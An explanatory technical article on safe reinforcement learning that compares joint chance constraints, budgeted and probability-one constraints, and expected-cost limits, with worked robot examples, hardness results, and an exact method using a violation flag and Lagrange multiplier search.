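# Joint chance constraints in safe reinforcement learning and their approximation by limits on expected cumulative cost

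## What does it mean to limit visits to unsafe states?

In safe reinforcement learning and control theory, a joint chance constraint limits the probability that a controller enters an unsafe state at any time during a task. The operator of a delivery robot might accept a 5% chance that a run includes a collision and ask for the fastest route within that limit. Optimising a controller under this constraint is hard, so researchers usually replace it with an easier one, a cap on the average number of unsafe visits per run. They often use the same cap in place of a related constraint, which requires the number of unsafe visits to stay within a fixed limit with probability one.

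Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting an expected total cost, a common approach to safe learning, is not equivalent to limiting a probability, which is how safety specifications for robots tend to be stated (for example, the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode). Whether the limit on expected cost is stricter or laxer than the requirement it replaces depends on the number the user picks for it. It also depends on whether unsafe steps are scattered across many runs or concentrated in a few, a difference the average doesn't show.

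### The decision problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of T steps. Episodes under the same policy can differ because the environment is random and the policy may be too. The probabilities and averages below are therefore taken over the distribution of episodes that one policy produces.

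The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The experiments in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) use γ = 0.99 for both rewards and safety costs, so an event 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

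The unsafe set contains the states that the policy should avoid. An indicator cost equals 1 for each step in the unsafe set and 0 for every other step. The undiscounted sum of these costs over an episode is the visit count N, a random variable between 0 and T. Its mean, E[N], is the expected cumulative cost.

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with limits on expected cumulative costs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) depicts it as the usual loop between agent and environment, with cost signals alongside the reward and a threshold for each cost. Some authors use the term for any kind of constraint, but here it means limits on expectations. The classical solution method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ. The learner maximises expected reward minus λ times expected cost, raising λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it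 when the cost is below the limit. If reward and cost share a discount factor, they can be combined into a single reward that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as a reason why expected-cost limits are popular.

### Four requirements

Take a robot that crosses a yard with a pond in T = 10 steps, and let the unsafe set be every position with a wheel in the water. "Keep the robot out of the pond" could mean any of these:

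- probability-one constraint: P(N ≤ d) = 1
- joint chance constraint: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ
- budgeted chance constraint: P(N ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ
- expected-cost limit: E[N] ≤ ξ

The probability-one constraint sets a budget d on visits to unsafe states, which an episode must have zero probability of exceeding. With d = 3, the robot may wet its wheels three times on every run and still comply, but a fourth wetting on one run in a billion breaks the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this requirement for a damage signal that is 0 or 1 at each step. It describes the budget as a tolerance to damage, with d = 0 as the strictest case. A budget suits any resource that can run out. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) mentions an electric car whose total energy use has to stay below what the battery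 holds until it reaches a charger.

Noise can make a probability-one constraint impossible to satisfy. Suppose that at any step, a gust of wind has a tiny probability of leaving the robot in the water, wherever it was the step before. Then ten wet steps in a row also have some much smaller probability, so no policy complies with any budget below 10.

A joint chance constraint requires that at most a fraction δ of episodes include any visit to an unsafe state. With δ = 5%, at least 95% of runs must avoid the pond entirely. The constraint doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% are, so a run with one wet wheel counts the same as a run with ten steps at the bottom of the pond. This is the natural requirement when a single entry ends the mission. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of Mars rovers, whose engineers at NASA want safety at least with high probability and have little use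 for a constraint that holds "on average". *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reversible from irreversible violations. An office at 26 °C in summer instead of the nominal 23 °C is a reversible violation, and it makes sense to count the hours it lasts. A crashed aircraft is an irreversible violation, and the number of time steps it stays crashed doesn't matter.

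The budgeted chance constraint requires a run to stay within a budget of d unsafe steps with probability at least 1 − δ. With d = 3 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must have no more than three wet steps, and the rest may have any number. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list it in the form "the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold is at most ε". It reduces to the joint chance constraint when d = 0 and to the probability-one constraint when δ = 0.

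The expected-cost limit restricts the average number of unsafe visits per episode, not the number in any single episode. A policy can therefore satisfy it by making a few unsafe visits in many episodes or many unsafe visits in a few. The threshold ξ is a number of visits and can lie anywhere between 0 and T, whereas δ is a probability. This difference is easy to miss because papers reuse letters. Wachi, Shen and Sui write ξ for the threshold in both kinds of constraint. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses α for both the allowed probability of violation and the limit on discounted expected visits. In the work of Schmid, Miller and colleagues, α is the required probability of safety, which is 1 − δ.

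### Two policies with the same average

Under policy A, the robot is in the water with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. Under policy B, there is a 1% probability that the robot drives into the pond at step 1 and stays there for all ten steps. Otherwise, it never touches the water.

Under A, the visit count N has a binomial distribution with mean E[N] = 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. The probability of no visits is 0.99¹⁰ = 90.44%, so P(N ≥ 1) = 9.56%. Under B, N is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Its mean is also 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, but P(N ≥ 1) is only 1%.

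Here is how the two compare with δ = 5% and d = 3. The expected-cost limit appears twice because ξ could naturally be set to either the visit budget d or the allowed probability δ.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| P(N ≤ 3) = 1 | fails (about 2 runs in a million exceed the budget) | fails (1 run in 100 exceeds it) |
| P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 5% | fails (9.56%) | meets it (1%) |
| P(N ≤ 3) ≥ 95% | meets it (99.9998%) | meets it (99%) |
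| E[N] ≤ 3 | meets it (0.10) | meets it (0.10) |
| E[N] ≤ 0.05 | fails (0.10) | fails (0.10) |

Which policy is safer depends on how water damages the robot. If first contact destroys it, A loses nearly ten robots in a hundred runs and B loses one. If only long immersion does damage, A is practically harmless, while B still loses one robot in a hundred runs.

The last two rows are the troubling ones. The joint chance constraint accepts B and rejects A, and no value of ξ reproduces that verdict. Any ξ of 0.10 or more lets both policies through, and any smaller ξ shuts both out. The reason is that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

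E[N] = P(unsafe at step 1) + P(unsafe at step 2) + … + P(unsafe at step T).

Under both policies, every term on the right is 1%. For B, the chance of being in the pond at step 7 equals the chance of having driven in at step 1. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies the same terms by the same weights. The policies differ only in how unsafe steps occur together within an episode, which a sum over single steps doesn't measure.

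The joint chance constraint also limits an expectation, because P(N ≥ 1) is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 when the episode contains any visit and 0 when it contains none. Mestres and colleagues therefore write both requirements as limits on the expected value of some function of the whole trajectory. That function is a sum of per-step costs for the expected-cost limit, whereas for the joint chance constraint it is the 0-or-1 variable, which depends on the entire path and does not split into separate costs for each step.

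### One step, a whole episode, or a moving window

Individual chance constraints limit the probability of being unsafe at each step separately. A policy that satisfies the joint chance constraint at level δ also satisfies every individual one at level δ, because any episode that is unsafe at step t has at least one unsafe visit. But satisfying every individual constraint at level δ doesn't guarantee satisfying the joint one. A and B both satisfy individual limits of 1% at every step, yet their chances of at least one unsafe visit are 9.56% and 1%, respectively.

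Those two numbers are close to the smallest and largest possible values. If each of ten steps is unsafe 1% of the time, P(N ≥ 1) is smallest when all the unsafe steps fall in the same episodes, as they do under B, and largest, at 10%, when no episode contains more than one. The gap widens as episodes get longer. Over 1,000 steps with independent 1% risks, the chance of at least one visit is 99.996%, even though each step still meets its 1% limit.

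*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) explains that individual limits are popular for systems that run indefinitely because, under mild assumptions about the dynamics, the probability of remaining safe at all times over an infinite run is zero. A joint chance constraint over such a run would therefore rule out every policy. Under Policy A, for example, if the robot kept going, its chance of having stayed safe throughout would fall to 37% after 100 steps and to 0.7% after 500. For tasks with a definite end, the same paper argues that a guarantee on the entire trajectory generally means more, and this reasoning motivates the whole-episode requirement here. A drawback is that a joint constraint involves the entire path of the system and not just its current state, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon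 Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues use an intermediate requirement. At every time step k, if the current state is safe, then the next T steps must all be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Mestres and colleagues call this a conditional chance constraint. The motive is again that no policy can guarantee a given probability of staying safe forever when disturbances are unbounded, but a policy may well be able to guarantee one over the next T steps.

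A renewed requirement is stricter than a whole-episode requirement in one way and looser in another. It is stricter about where the policy may go. For example, the robot might have a 1% chance of turning onto a dry slope from which it is certain to slide into the pond. Over the whole episode that is a 1% risk, which passes at δ = 5%. The policy fails the sliding-window version because the slope is a safe state from which the robot has no chance of staying dry.

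But over a long mission, the sliding-window version is much weaker. Suppose a policy avoids the unsafe set in each ten-step window with probability 95%, regardless of what happened before. A 200-step mission contains twenty such windows end to end, so the probability of avoiding the unsafe set in all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The policy can therefore meet the 95% requirement at every step and still enter the unsafe set in almost two out of three missions. The sliding-window requirement also doesn't constrain a policy while it is inside the unsafe set, so Policy B could stay in the pond indefinitely without violating the requirement any further.

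### Which requirement implies which

A replacement constraint is a conservative approximation of the original if every policy that satisfies the replacement also satisfies the original. Using one preserves the safety property but may lower the achievable reward. The replacement is a relaxation if every policy that satisfies the original also satisfies the replacement. The best reward under a relaxation is an upper bound on the reward that the original problem allows, but the policy that achieves it may well be unsafe by the original standard.

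Start with the probability-one constraint and the expected-cost limit at ξ = d. If N never exceeds d except on a set of episodes with probability zero, then

E[N] = Σ n · P(N = n) ≤ d · Σ P(N = n) = d,

since every value of n with a positive probability is at most d. So P(N ≤ d) = 1 implies E[N] ≤ d.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed the budget on most runs. For example, if a robot spends four steps in the water on three out of four runs and none on the fourth, its average is exactly 3, but it exceeds a budget of 3 on 75% of runs. An expected-cost limit equal to the budget is therefore a relaxation of the probability-one constraint. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues likewise call the probability-one constraint stricter than the conventional expected one.

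Lowering ξ doesn't fix this. For any ξ above zero, a policy can spend the whole episode in the pond with probability ξ/T and otherwise avoid it. Its E[N] is then ξ, but with probability ξ/T it exceeds every budget smaller than T. Only ξ = 0 rules out such policies, and it also forbids the visits that the budget was meant to allow. A policy can keep to a positive budget with certainty by never entering the unsafe set, but to earn the most reward the budget allows, it may have to track how much of the budget it has used, as Castellano and colleagues show with a small example.

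Each of the other two constraints implies the budgeted chance constraint. If the number of visits stays within d with probability 1, it does so with probability at least 1 − δ. An episode with no visits also has at most d of them, so P(N ≤ d) ≥ P(N = 0), and the joint chance constraint implies the budgeted one at the same δ. Neither converse holds, because policy A in the table meets the budgeted constraint but fails the other two.

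When d is at least 1, neither the probability-one constraint nor the joint chance constraint implies the other. A robot that wets its wheels exactly once on every run satisfies P(N ≤ 3) = 1 but violates the joint chance constraint for any δ below 1, because P(N ≥ 1) = 100%. Policy B has only a 1% chance of any visit, so it satisfies the joint chance constraint when δ is at least 1%, but it violates P(N ≤ 3) = 1 because it makes ten visits when it makes any. When d = 0, the probability-one constraint becomes P(N = 0) = 1, which is stricter than the joint chance constraint at any positive δ.

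The chance constraints do place some limit on the average, though a loose one. No episode contains more than T visits, so

E[N] ≤ T · P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Tδ,

which for ten steps and δ = 5% comes to 0.5. Policy B attains the first inequality exactly: 10 × 1% = 0.10. For the budgeted version, count at most d visits in the episodes that keep to the budget and at most T in the others. That gives E[N] ≤ d + (T − d)δ, or 3.35 in the example.

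In the other direction, a small enough limit on the average does guarantee the joint chance constraint, and a one-line inequality shows that ξ = δ is small enough. At ξ = δ the expected-cost limit is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint, and at ξ = d it is a relaxation of the probability-one constraint. The learning algorithm can be the same in both cases. In the pond example the two settings are 0.05 and 3, a factor of 60 apart. Describing a policy as trained "under a safety constraint" of this type therefore means little unless the description includes the value of ξ and the constraint that the limit replaces.

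### Another problem with the same name

The term "joint chance-constrained Markov decision process" refers to two different problems in the literature. In the papers by Schmid and his co-authors, it means the problem described so far, in which the model is given and the trajectory is random. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use it for a problem in which the model itself is random. They treat the case where the per-step costs are random and the transition probabilities are known, and the case where both are random.

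In this formulation, the model's costs and transition probabilities are uncertain because people estimate them from data. For any one draw of these values, a policy has an expected discounted total for each of several costs. The constraint requires that, with at least a chosen probability over the draws, all of these expected totals stay below their thresholds. "Joint" here refers to several cost limits holding at once, whereas in the trajectory problem it refers to all the time steps of one episode.

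A policy can meet a limit on expected visits with high probability over the possible environments and still enter unsafe states on some runs in each of them. Suppose the yard's condition is unknown, with a 90% chance that it is dry and a 10% chance that it is icy. At each step, a policy independently puts the robot in the pond with probability 1% on dry ground and 3% on ice. Over a 10-step run, the expected number of visits is 0.10 in the dry yard and 0.30 in the icy one. The policy satisfies a limit of 0.20 that must hold with probability 90% over the possible yards, because the dry yard meets it. The robot still enters the pond on 9.56% of runs in the dry yard and about 26% in the icy one.

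## Why is it hard to optimise a policy under a joint chance constraint?

Wachi and colleagues write in an appendix that solving the joint chance-constrained problem without approximation is "extremely challenging". The difficulty can have several unrelated causes, and an application can easily face one without the others. The event "at least one unsafe visit" is not a sum over steps, so the standard algorithm does not work. In continuous control, the acceptable controllers can fall into disconnected groups, and the probability is an integral over many variables. Some related problems are provably intractable. Estimating the probability of rare violations also takes a great many episodes.

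### The best action can depend on past violations

Dynamic programming, the standard way to optimise a policy when the model is known, works backwards from the last step. For each state x at step t, it computes the most reward the agent can still expect to collect:

V_t(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V_{t+1}(x′) ], summing over next states x′.

This works because the total reward is a sum. Later actions can't change the reward the agent collected before reaching x, so the best action at x doesn't depend on how the agent got there. An expected-cost limit preserves this property because subtracting a penalty λ from the reward at every unsafe step still leaves a sum.

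Under a joint chance constraint, the agent incurs the penalty λ only at its first unsafe visit. Entering the water from x therefore adds λ on a run with no earlier unsafe visit and nothing on a run that already has one. The recursion has only one entry for x at each step, so it cannot represent both cases.

Suppose a gust blows a robot into a pond at the start of 10% of runs, and no policy can prevent it. With or without the gust, the robot next stands at the same point x on the bank. From there it can wade through the water for a reward of 1, which always counts as an unsafe visit, or stay on land for a reward of 0. The constraint limits the probability of any unsafe visit during a run to δ = 10%.

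Under a memoryless policy, the robot wades with some fixed probability p whenever it is at x. The chance of at least one unsafe visit is then 0.1 + 0.9p, so p must be 0 to meet the limit, and the expected reward is 0. A policy that can depend on whether the gust occurred can make the robot wade only on runs where it has already been in the water. The chance of at least one unsafe visit then stays at exactly 10%, and the expected reward is 0.1. No policy that meets the limit has a higher expected reward, because any wading on the other runs would raise the chance above 10%.

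Memory makes no such difference under an expected-cost limit. The policy with memory averages 0.2 visits per run. A memoryless policy that wades 10% of the time has the same average and also earns 0.1, but it makes at least one visit on 19% of runs.

In the example, the recursion could use an average penalty: 90% of the runs that reach x are clean, so wading adds 0.9λ on average. But in a longer task, the share of clean runs depends on the policy's actions at earlier steps, which a backward recursion hasn't determined yet. Schmid and colleagues describe this obstacle in their 2023 paper, where the naive approach puts the whole penalty into the cost of the final step, which makes that cost depend on the full trajectory.

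The obstacle appears only when reward and safety both matter. Dynamic programming on the original states is enough to maximise the probability of safety alone. The best chance of staying safe from x onwards is 0 if x is unsafe, and otherwise it is the highest average of the same quantity over the next states that any action can achieve. The agent doesn't need to remember whether its run has already failed, because nothing it does can rescue a failed run. When the agent must also collect reward, that information becomes useful.

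Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) note in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* that existing methods for constrained Markov decision processes are "not directly applicable" to a joint chance constraint, because it lacks this sum structure. The missing memory can be supplied by adding one bit to the state, a flag that records whether a violation has already occurred.

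### Separate safe regions and a large integral

Chance constraints generally don't give convex sets, where a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An algorithm that keeps making small improvements can therefore get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This can't happen when a convex cost is minimised over a convex set, because every local minimum is then also a global minimum.

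Suppose the pond extends one metre to either side of the robot's direct path, and the controller chooses only the sideways position u at which to pass. Wind adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a metre. At u = 2 and at u = −2, the robot ends up in the pond 2.3% of the time, which is within the limit of δ = 5%, but at u = 0 it does so 95% of the time. The acceptable values of u therefore form two separate regions. With ten ponds in a row, each of which the robot can pass on either side, there may be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, and an algorithm that only takes small steps between acceptable controllers will stay in the region where it started.

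A Mars landing problem studied by Ono and colleagues shows a similar effect on real terrain. Their algorithm picks a landing target to minimise the distance a rover must then drive to visit scientific sites, and uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to limit the expected number of failures. With a 1% risk limit, the best target is near a site labelled D, and the expected drive is 637.81 m. With a 0.1% limit, the target moves to site E and the expected drive grows to 644.82 m, but the computed risk drops to 0.016%, about a sixth of the limit. No value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, because the best target jumps from one site to the other as λ changes.

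Randomising between controllers would fill such gaps. If a coin toss before the mission decides which of two controllers to use, the probability of violation and the expected reward are both weighted averages of the two controllers' values. The constraint is therefore linear in the mixing probabilities. The non-convexity comes from searching over the settings of one controller, such as u above or the weights of a neural network.

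Computing the probability in the constraint is a separate problem, because in principle it is an integral over every disturbance in the episode. A path-planning test by Ono and colleagues has 50 steps with a two-dimensional disturbance at each, so the integral has 100 variables. Trying every combination of ten values per variable would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. If the controller observes the state and the disturbances are independent from step to step, the backward recursion for safety replaces this integral with 50 rounds of two-dimensional integrals, which a computer can easily handle.

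The dimension of the state then limits which problems can be solved. The Mars problem covers a square of 2 km by 2 km at a resolution of one metre, so it has four million states at each time step. Adding two velocities with 2,000 possible values each would raise this to 16 trillion. A coarser grid reduces computation but introduces errors in the computed safety. Schmid and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on the effect of such errors.

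In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues note that non-convexity and difficult integrals affect individual chance constraints just as much as joint ones, and that only the dependence on the past is specific to joint constraints.

### What the hardness theorems cover

Several theorems prove that chance-constrained decision problems are intractable, but most of them concern harder problems than optimising a policy under a limit on P(N ≥ 1).

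Xu and Mannor prove in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that it is NP-hard to maximise expected total reward while requiring the total to reach a target V with probability at least α. An algorithm that solved this problem in time polynomial in the length of the input would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of packing, routing and scheduling problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

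The proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which one must pick items worth at least V in total without exceeding a weight limit W, as a policy optimisation problem. The agent decides whether to take each item in turn. Taking item i earns its value v_i, but the agent survives only with probability 2^(−w_i), where w_i is the item's weight. Otherwise it incurs a penalty so large that it can no longer reach V. Survival probabilities multiply, so the weights add up in the exponent. A policy therefore reaches V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when the items it takes solve the knapsack problem.

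This argument needs item values with many digits and a compact way to write probabilities such as 2^(−w). Written as a ratio of binary integers, that probability takes about w digits, so the weights would be no larger than the length of the input, and knapsack problems with such small weights are easy. If all rewards are whole numbers of size at most K, Xu and Mannor can solve the problem in time polynomial in K and in the numbers of steps, states and actions by adding the running total of rewards to the state.

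The same construction works for unsafe visits, with the visit count as the running total. The count rises by at most 1 per step and needs only the values 0 to d and "over budget". For the joint chance constraint, it needs only two values, "no visit yet" and "at least one". Large numbers in the reward don't increase the number of values, since the constraint doesn't require the agent to track its reward.

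Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, prove stronger results for costs written as binary numbers. They study the problem of deciding whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget B with at least a given probability. For processes without loops, this is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Even when there are no decisions to make, checking whether a random process stays within budget with the required probability is at least as hard as any problem in NP. For processes with loops, and conditions that may combine several inequalities on the cost, the problem is EXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. They leave open whether the problem is still EXP-complete when the only condition is "cost at most B".

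The difficulty again comes from the running total, as a small example of theirs shows. The budget is 5, and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. It should take the sure 3 after a first cost of 1, and gamble after a first cost of 3. That policy stays within the budget 75% of the time, whereas always making the same choice does so only 50% of the time. An optimal policy may therefore need a different action for each running total, and a budget with 20 digits allows roughly 10²⁰ totals. A visit count never exceeds T, so it has at most T + 1 possible totals. P(N ≥ 1) is the probability of ever reaching a given set of states, and Haase and Kiefer mention that problems about such probabilities are solvable in polynomial time.

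Partial observation makes it hard to limit even a plain count of unsafe visits. Take a logical formula with m clauses, each a list of alternatives such as "A is true or B is false". At the start of the episode, the environment picks one clause at random and hides it. At each step, the agent sets one variable to true or false, seeing only the step number. The run is safe if these settings satisfy the hidden clause, and otherwise ends with one unsafe visit. A policy with P(N ≥ 1) below 1/m exists exactly when one assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to satisfy that one, which is trivial.

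Settling for policies with little memory doesn't make partial observation easy either. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), it is already NP-complete to decide whether such policies can bring the probability of reaching a target arbitrarily close to 1. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent doesn't see the full state.)

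None of these theorems rules out an efficient exact method when the model is finite and known, the agent sees the state, and the constraint is P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. Efficient here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of states, so the method could still be impractical for a model with 16 trillion states.

### Rare violations take thousands of episodes to measure

Without a trustworthy model, one has to run a policy and count its violations. Suppose n episodes go by without any. If the true probability of violation were δ, this would happen with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. To support P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ at 95% confidence, that number has to be at most 0.05, so

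n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 3/δ.

For δ = 5% this comes to 59 episodes, for 1% to 299, and for 0.1% to 2,995. At ten minutes per episode, 2,995 episodes take three weeks of non-stop running. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes.

Ono and colleagues report that before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% and 96% respectively. These limits are loose by the standards of this literature, but confirming them by trial with 95% confidence would still have taken 32 consecutive safe landings for Spirit and 74 for Opportunity. The probabilities therefore had to come from models.

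A policy that meets the limit can also still fail a test that allows no violations. A policy with a true risk of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, gets through 2,995 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. An optimal policy's risk will often be closer to the limit, because taking less risk than allowed tends to reduce reward. Showing that a policy with a risk of 0.09% meets the 0.1% limit takes roughly 250,000 episodes.

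Simulation makes large samples practical, but even 10,000 runs can be too few. Ono and colleagues simulated a policy 10,000 times under a 0.1% limit and found a failure rate of 0.06%, or six failures. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, six or fewer failures would occur in about 13% of such tests, so the simulations alone don't show with 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit. The guarantee comes instead from a calculation with a known model.

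The policy keeps changing during learning, so the sampling has to be repeated, and episodes from old policies are only indirect evidence about the new one. Testing many candidates also increases the chance of selecting an unsafe one. If 100 policies all have a true risk just above δ, about five will pass the 3/δ test by luck.

One 0-or-1 outcome per episode also gives a learner little information about how to change the policy. At a violation probability of 0.1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains no violation about 90% of the time, and a gradient estimated only from those outcomes is then zero. When a violation does occur, the basic estimator attributes it to every action in the episode, including those that had nothing to do with it. This makes the gradient estimate very noisy, although better estimators can reduce the noise to some extent.

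Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], instead of the probability of any unsafe step, P(N ≥ 1), doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed for verification, and in the worst case increases it. A policy might spend all T steps in the unsafe set, but only in very rare episodes. Confirming E[N] ≤ 0.001 from episodes with no unsafe steps would then require showing that these rare episodes have a probability of at most 0.001/T. With T = 10, that takes about 30,000 episodes, ten times as many as confirming P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.001.

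### Where "extremely challenging" is accurate

Wachi and colleagues call the problem "extremely challenging", which is too strong when the model is finite and known and the states are observed. They attribute this judgement to Ono and colleagues, who argue that the difficulty arises because the joint chance constraint is not a sum over time steps. In this setting, a flag added to the state to record whether a violation has occurred removes that obstacle with little extra computation. The flag doubles the number of states, so the Mars landing problem would grow from four million states per step to eight million. Ono and colleagues solved their approximate version of that problem in about three minutes on average, on a computer with 2 GB of memory.

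It is much more accurate for the setting in which Wachi and colleagues work. Their agent has to stay safe while it is still learning the safety costs, and in their harder experiments the states are continuous and a neural network represents the policy. But deep reinforcement learning generally isn't guaranteed to find the best policy in such environments even without a safety constraint. Most of the difficulty there would remain if they replaced the joint chance constraint with a limit on expected visits.

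## When can the exact problem be solved?

Adding a flag to the state that records whether a violation has occurred turns a joint chance constraint over a finite episode into an ordinary limit on expected cost, with no approximation. Standard methods can find the best policy if the model is finite and known and the agent observes the state. The same idea works when the constraint allows several unsafe visits and, under further assumptions, for tasks that never end.

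### One extra bit

The violation flag z is 0 at the start of an episode, or 1 if the episode starts in the unsafe set. After each step,

z_{t+1} = 1 if z_t = 1 or x_{t+1} is unsafe, and z_{t+1} = 0 otherwise.

The policy's action now depends on the pair (x, z) instead of on x alone. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the enlarged problem is still a Markov decision process, with at most twice as many states.

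The cost signal changes too. Instead of charging 1 for every unsafe step, charge 1 only at the step where z switches from 0 to 1. A run that is in the water at steps 3, 4 and 8 has a visit count of 3 but a flag cost of 1, which it incurs at step 3. The total flag cost of an episode equals the final value z_T, which is 1 if the episode contains any unsafe visit and 0 if it contains none. Therefore

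E[total flag cost] = E[z_T] = P(N ≥ 1),

and limiting the left side to δ is the joint chance constraint itself. Policies A and B in the pond example both average 0.10 visits, but their expected flag costs are 0.0956 and 0.01.

The equality fails if the flag cost has a discount factor, though the reward may have one. With γ = 0.99, a policy whose first violations all happen at step 100 could violate on 13.7% of runs and still meet a discounted limit of 5%.

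Before the flag was introduced, Wang and Gros (2022) gave an exact method in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*. They also enlarged the state, but they added an entire function, which makes the recursion much harder to compute. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues replaced that function with the flag, a single bit. They note that researchers working on temporal-logic specifications (formal rules about the order of events) had used similar additions for finite models.

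In the memory example, where a gust has already put the robot in the water on 10% of runs, the flag splits the point x on the bank into two states. The robot is at (x, 1) on 10% of runs and at (x, 0) on the rest. Let λ be the price of a first violation:

- at (x, 1), wading earns 1 and staying on land earns 0
- at (x, 0), wading earns 1 − λ and staying on land earns 0

The best policy always wades at (x, 1), and it wades at (x, 0) only if λ is below 1. So for any λ above 1, ordinary backward recursion now finds the policy "wade only after a gust", which is optimal for δ = 10%.

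### Searching for the multiplier

Schmid and colleagues turned this into a general algorithm. They minimise an expected cost instead of maximising a reward, and require safety with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method starts with two backward recursions on the original states. One ignores safety and gives the cheapest policy, and the other ignores cost and gives the safest. If even the safest policy falls short of 1 − δ, the problem has no solution. If the cheapest policy already reaches 1 − δ, it is the answer. Otherwise the algorithm has to trade cost against safety, and for this it uses the flag:

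J_T(x, z) = ℓ_T(x) − λ(1 − z)

J_t(x, z) = min over a of [ ℓ(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · J_{t+1}(x′, z′) ],

where z′ is the updated flag, ℓ is the cost of a step and ℓ_T is the cost of the final state. A run that ends with z = 0 receives a bonus of λ, which has the same effect on the policy as a charge of λ at the first violation. For a given λ, the recursion produces a policy that minimises expected cost minus λ times the probability of safety.

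Raising λ never makes the resulting policy less safe or cheaper, so the algorithm can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval. The interval starts at 0 and ends at

λ_max = (cost of safest policy − cost of cheapest policy) / (safety of safest policy − (1 − δ)).

At each midpoint, the algorithm computes the policy and its safety, then keeps the half of the interval that contains the right λ. After M halvings, the cost of the policy it constructs exceeds the optimum by at most λ_max / (4 · 2ᴹ). With 20 halvings, this bound is about λ_max divided by four million.

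Doubling the number of states adds little computation. After a violation, λ no longer matters, so the best policy is the one with the lowest cost, which the algorithm has already computed. For each new λ, the algorithm recomputes the policy only for the safe states with z = 0. Schmid and colleagues found their method slightly faster than that of Ono and colleagues, which has no flag but recomputes the policy for all states whenever λ changes.

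### Why the optimum may mix two policies

Suppose the limit in the memory example is δ = 28% instead of 10%. Wading only after a gust violates the constraint on 10% of runs and earns an expected reward of 0.1, while wading on every run violates it on 100% and earns 1. No deterministic policy has a risk in between, so the best one that meets the limit still earns 0.1. But the operator can choose between these two policies at random before each run, always wading with probability 20% and wading only after a gust otherwise. The risk is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%, and the expected reward rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

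No single λ produces this mixture by itself. Below λ = 1 the recursion returns "always wade", above it "wade only after a gust", and at exactly 1 the two policies tie. In general, let V_low and V_high be the safety of the two policies on either side of the right λ. The algorithm picks the safer one with probability

p = (1 − δ − V_low) / (V_high − V_low),

which gives a safety of exactly 1 − δ. Schmid and colleagues prove that two deterministic policies are always enough. Each policy matters only through its expected cost and its safety, so it is a point in a plane, and mixing fills in the straight lines between such points. If the curve of best trade-offs has no straight segments, one deterministic policy is enough.

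A mixed policy draws one policy at random for each run, and its guarantee applies to the draw and the run together. In the one fifth of runs where "always wade" is drawn, a violation is certain. A mixture is therefore no use to an operator who needs the limit to hold whichever policy is drawn.

Halving reaches the exact λ only in the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two linear programs, which give the exact optimum of a finite problem in finitely many computations. The first program finds λ but maximises only the value of the starting state, so its values for other states may be too low to show which actions are best. The second program keeps λ fixed and corrects those values. The algorithm then mixes the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies that are optimal for this λ.

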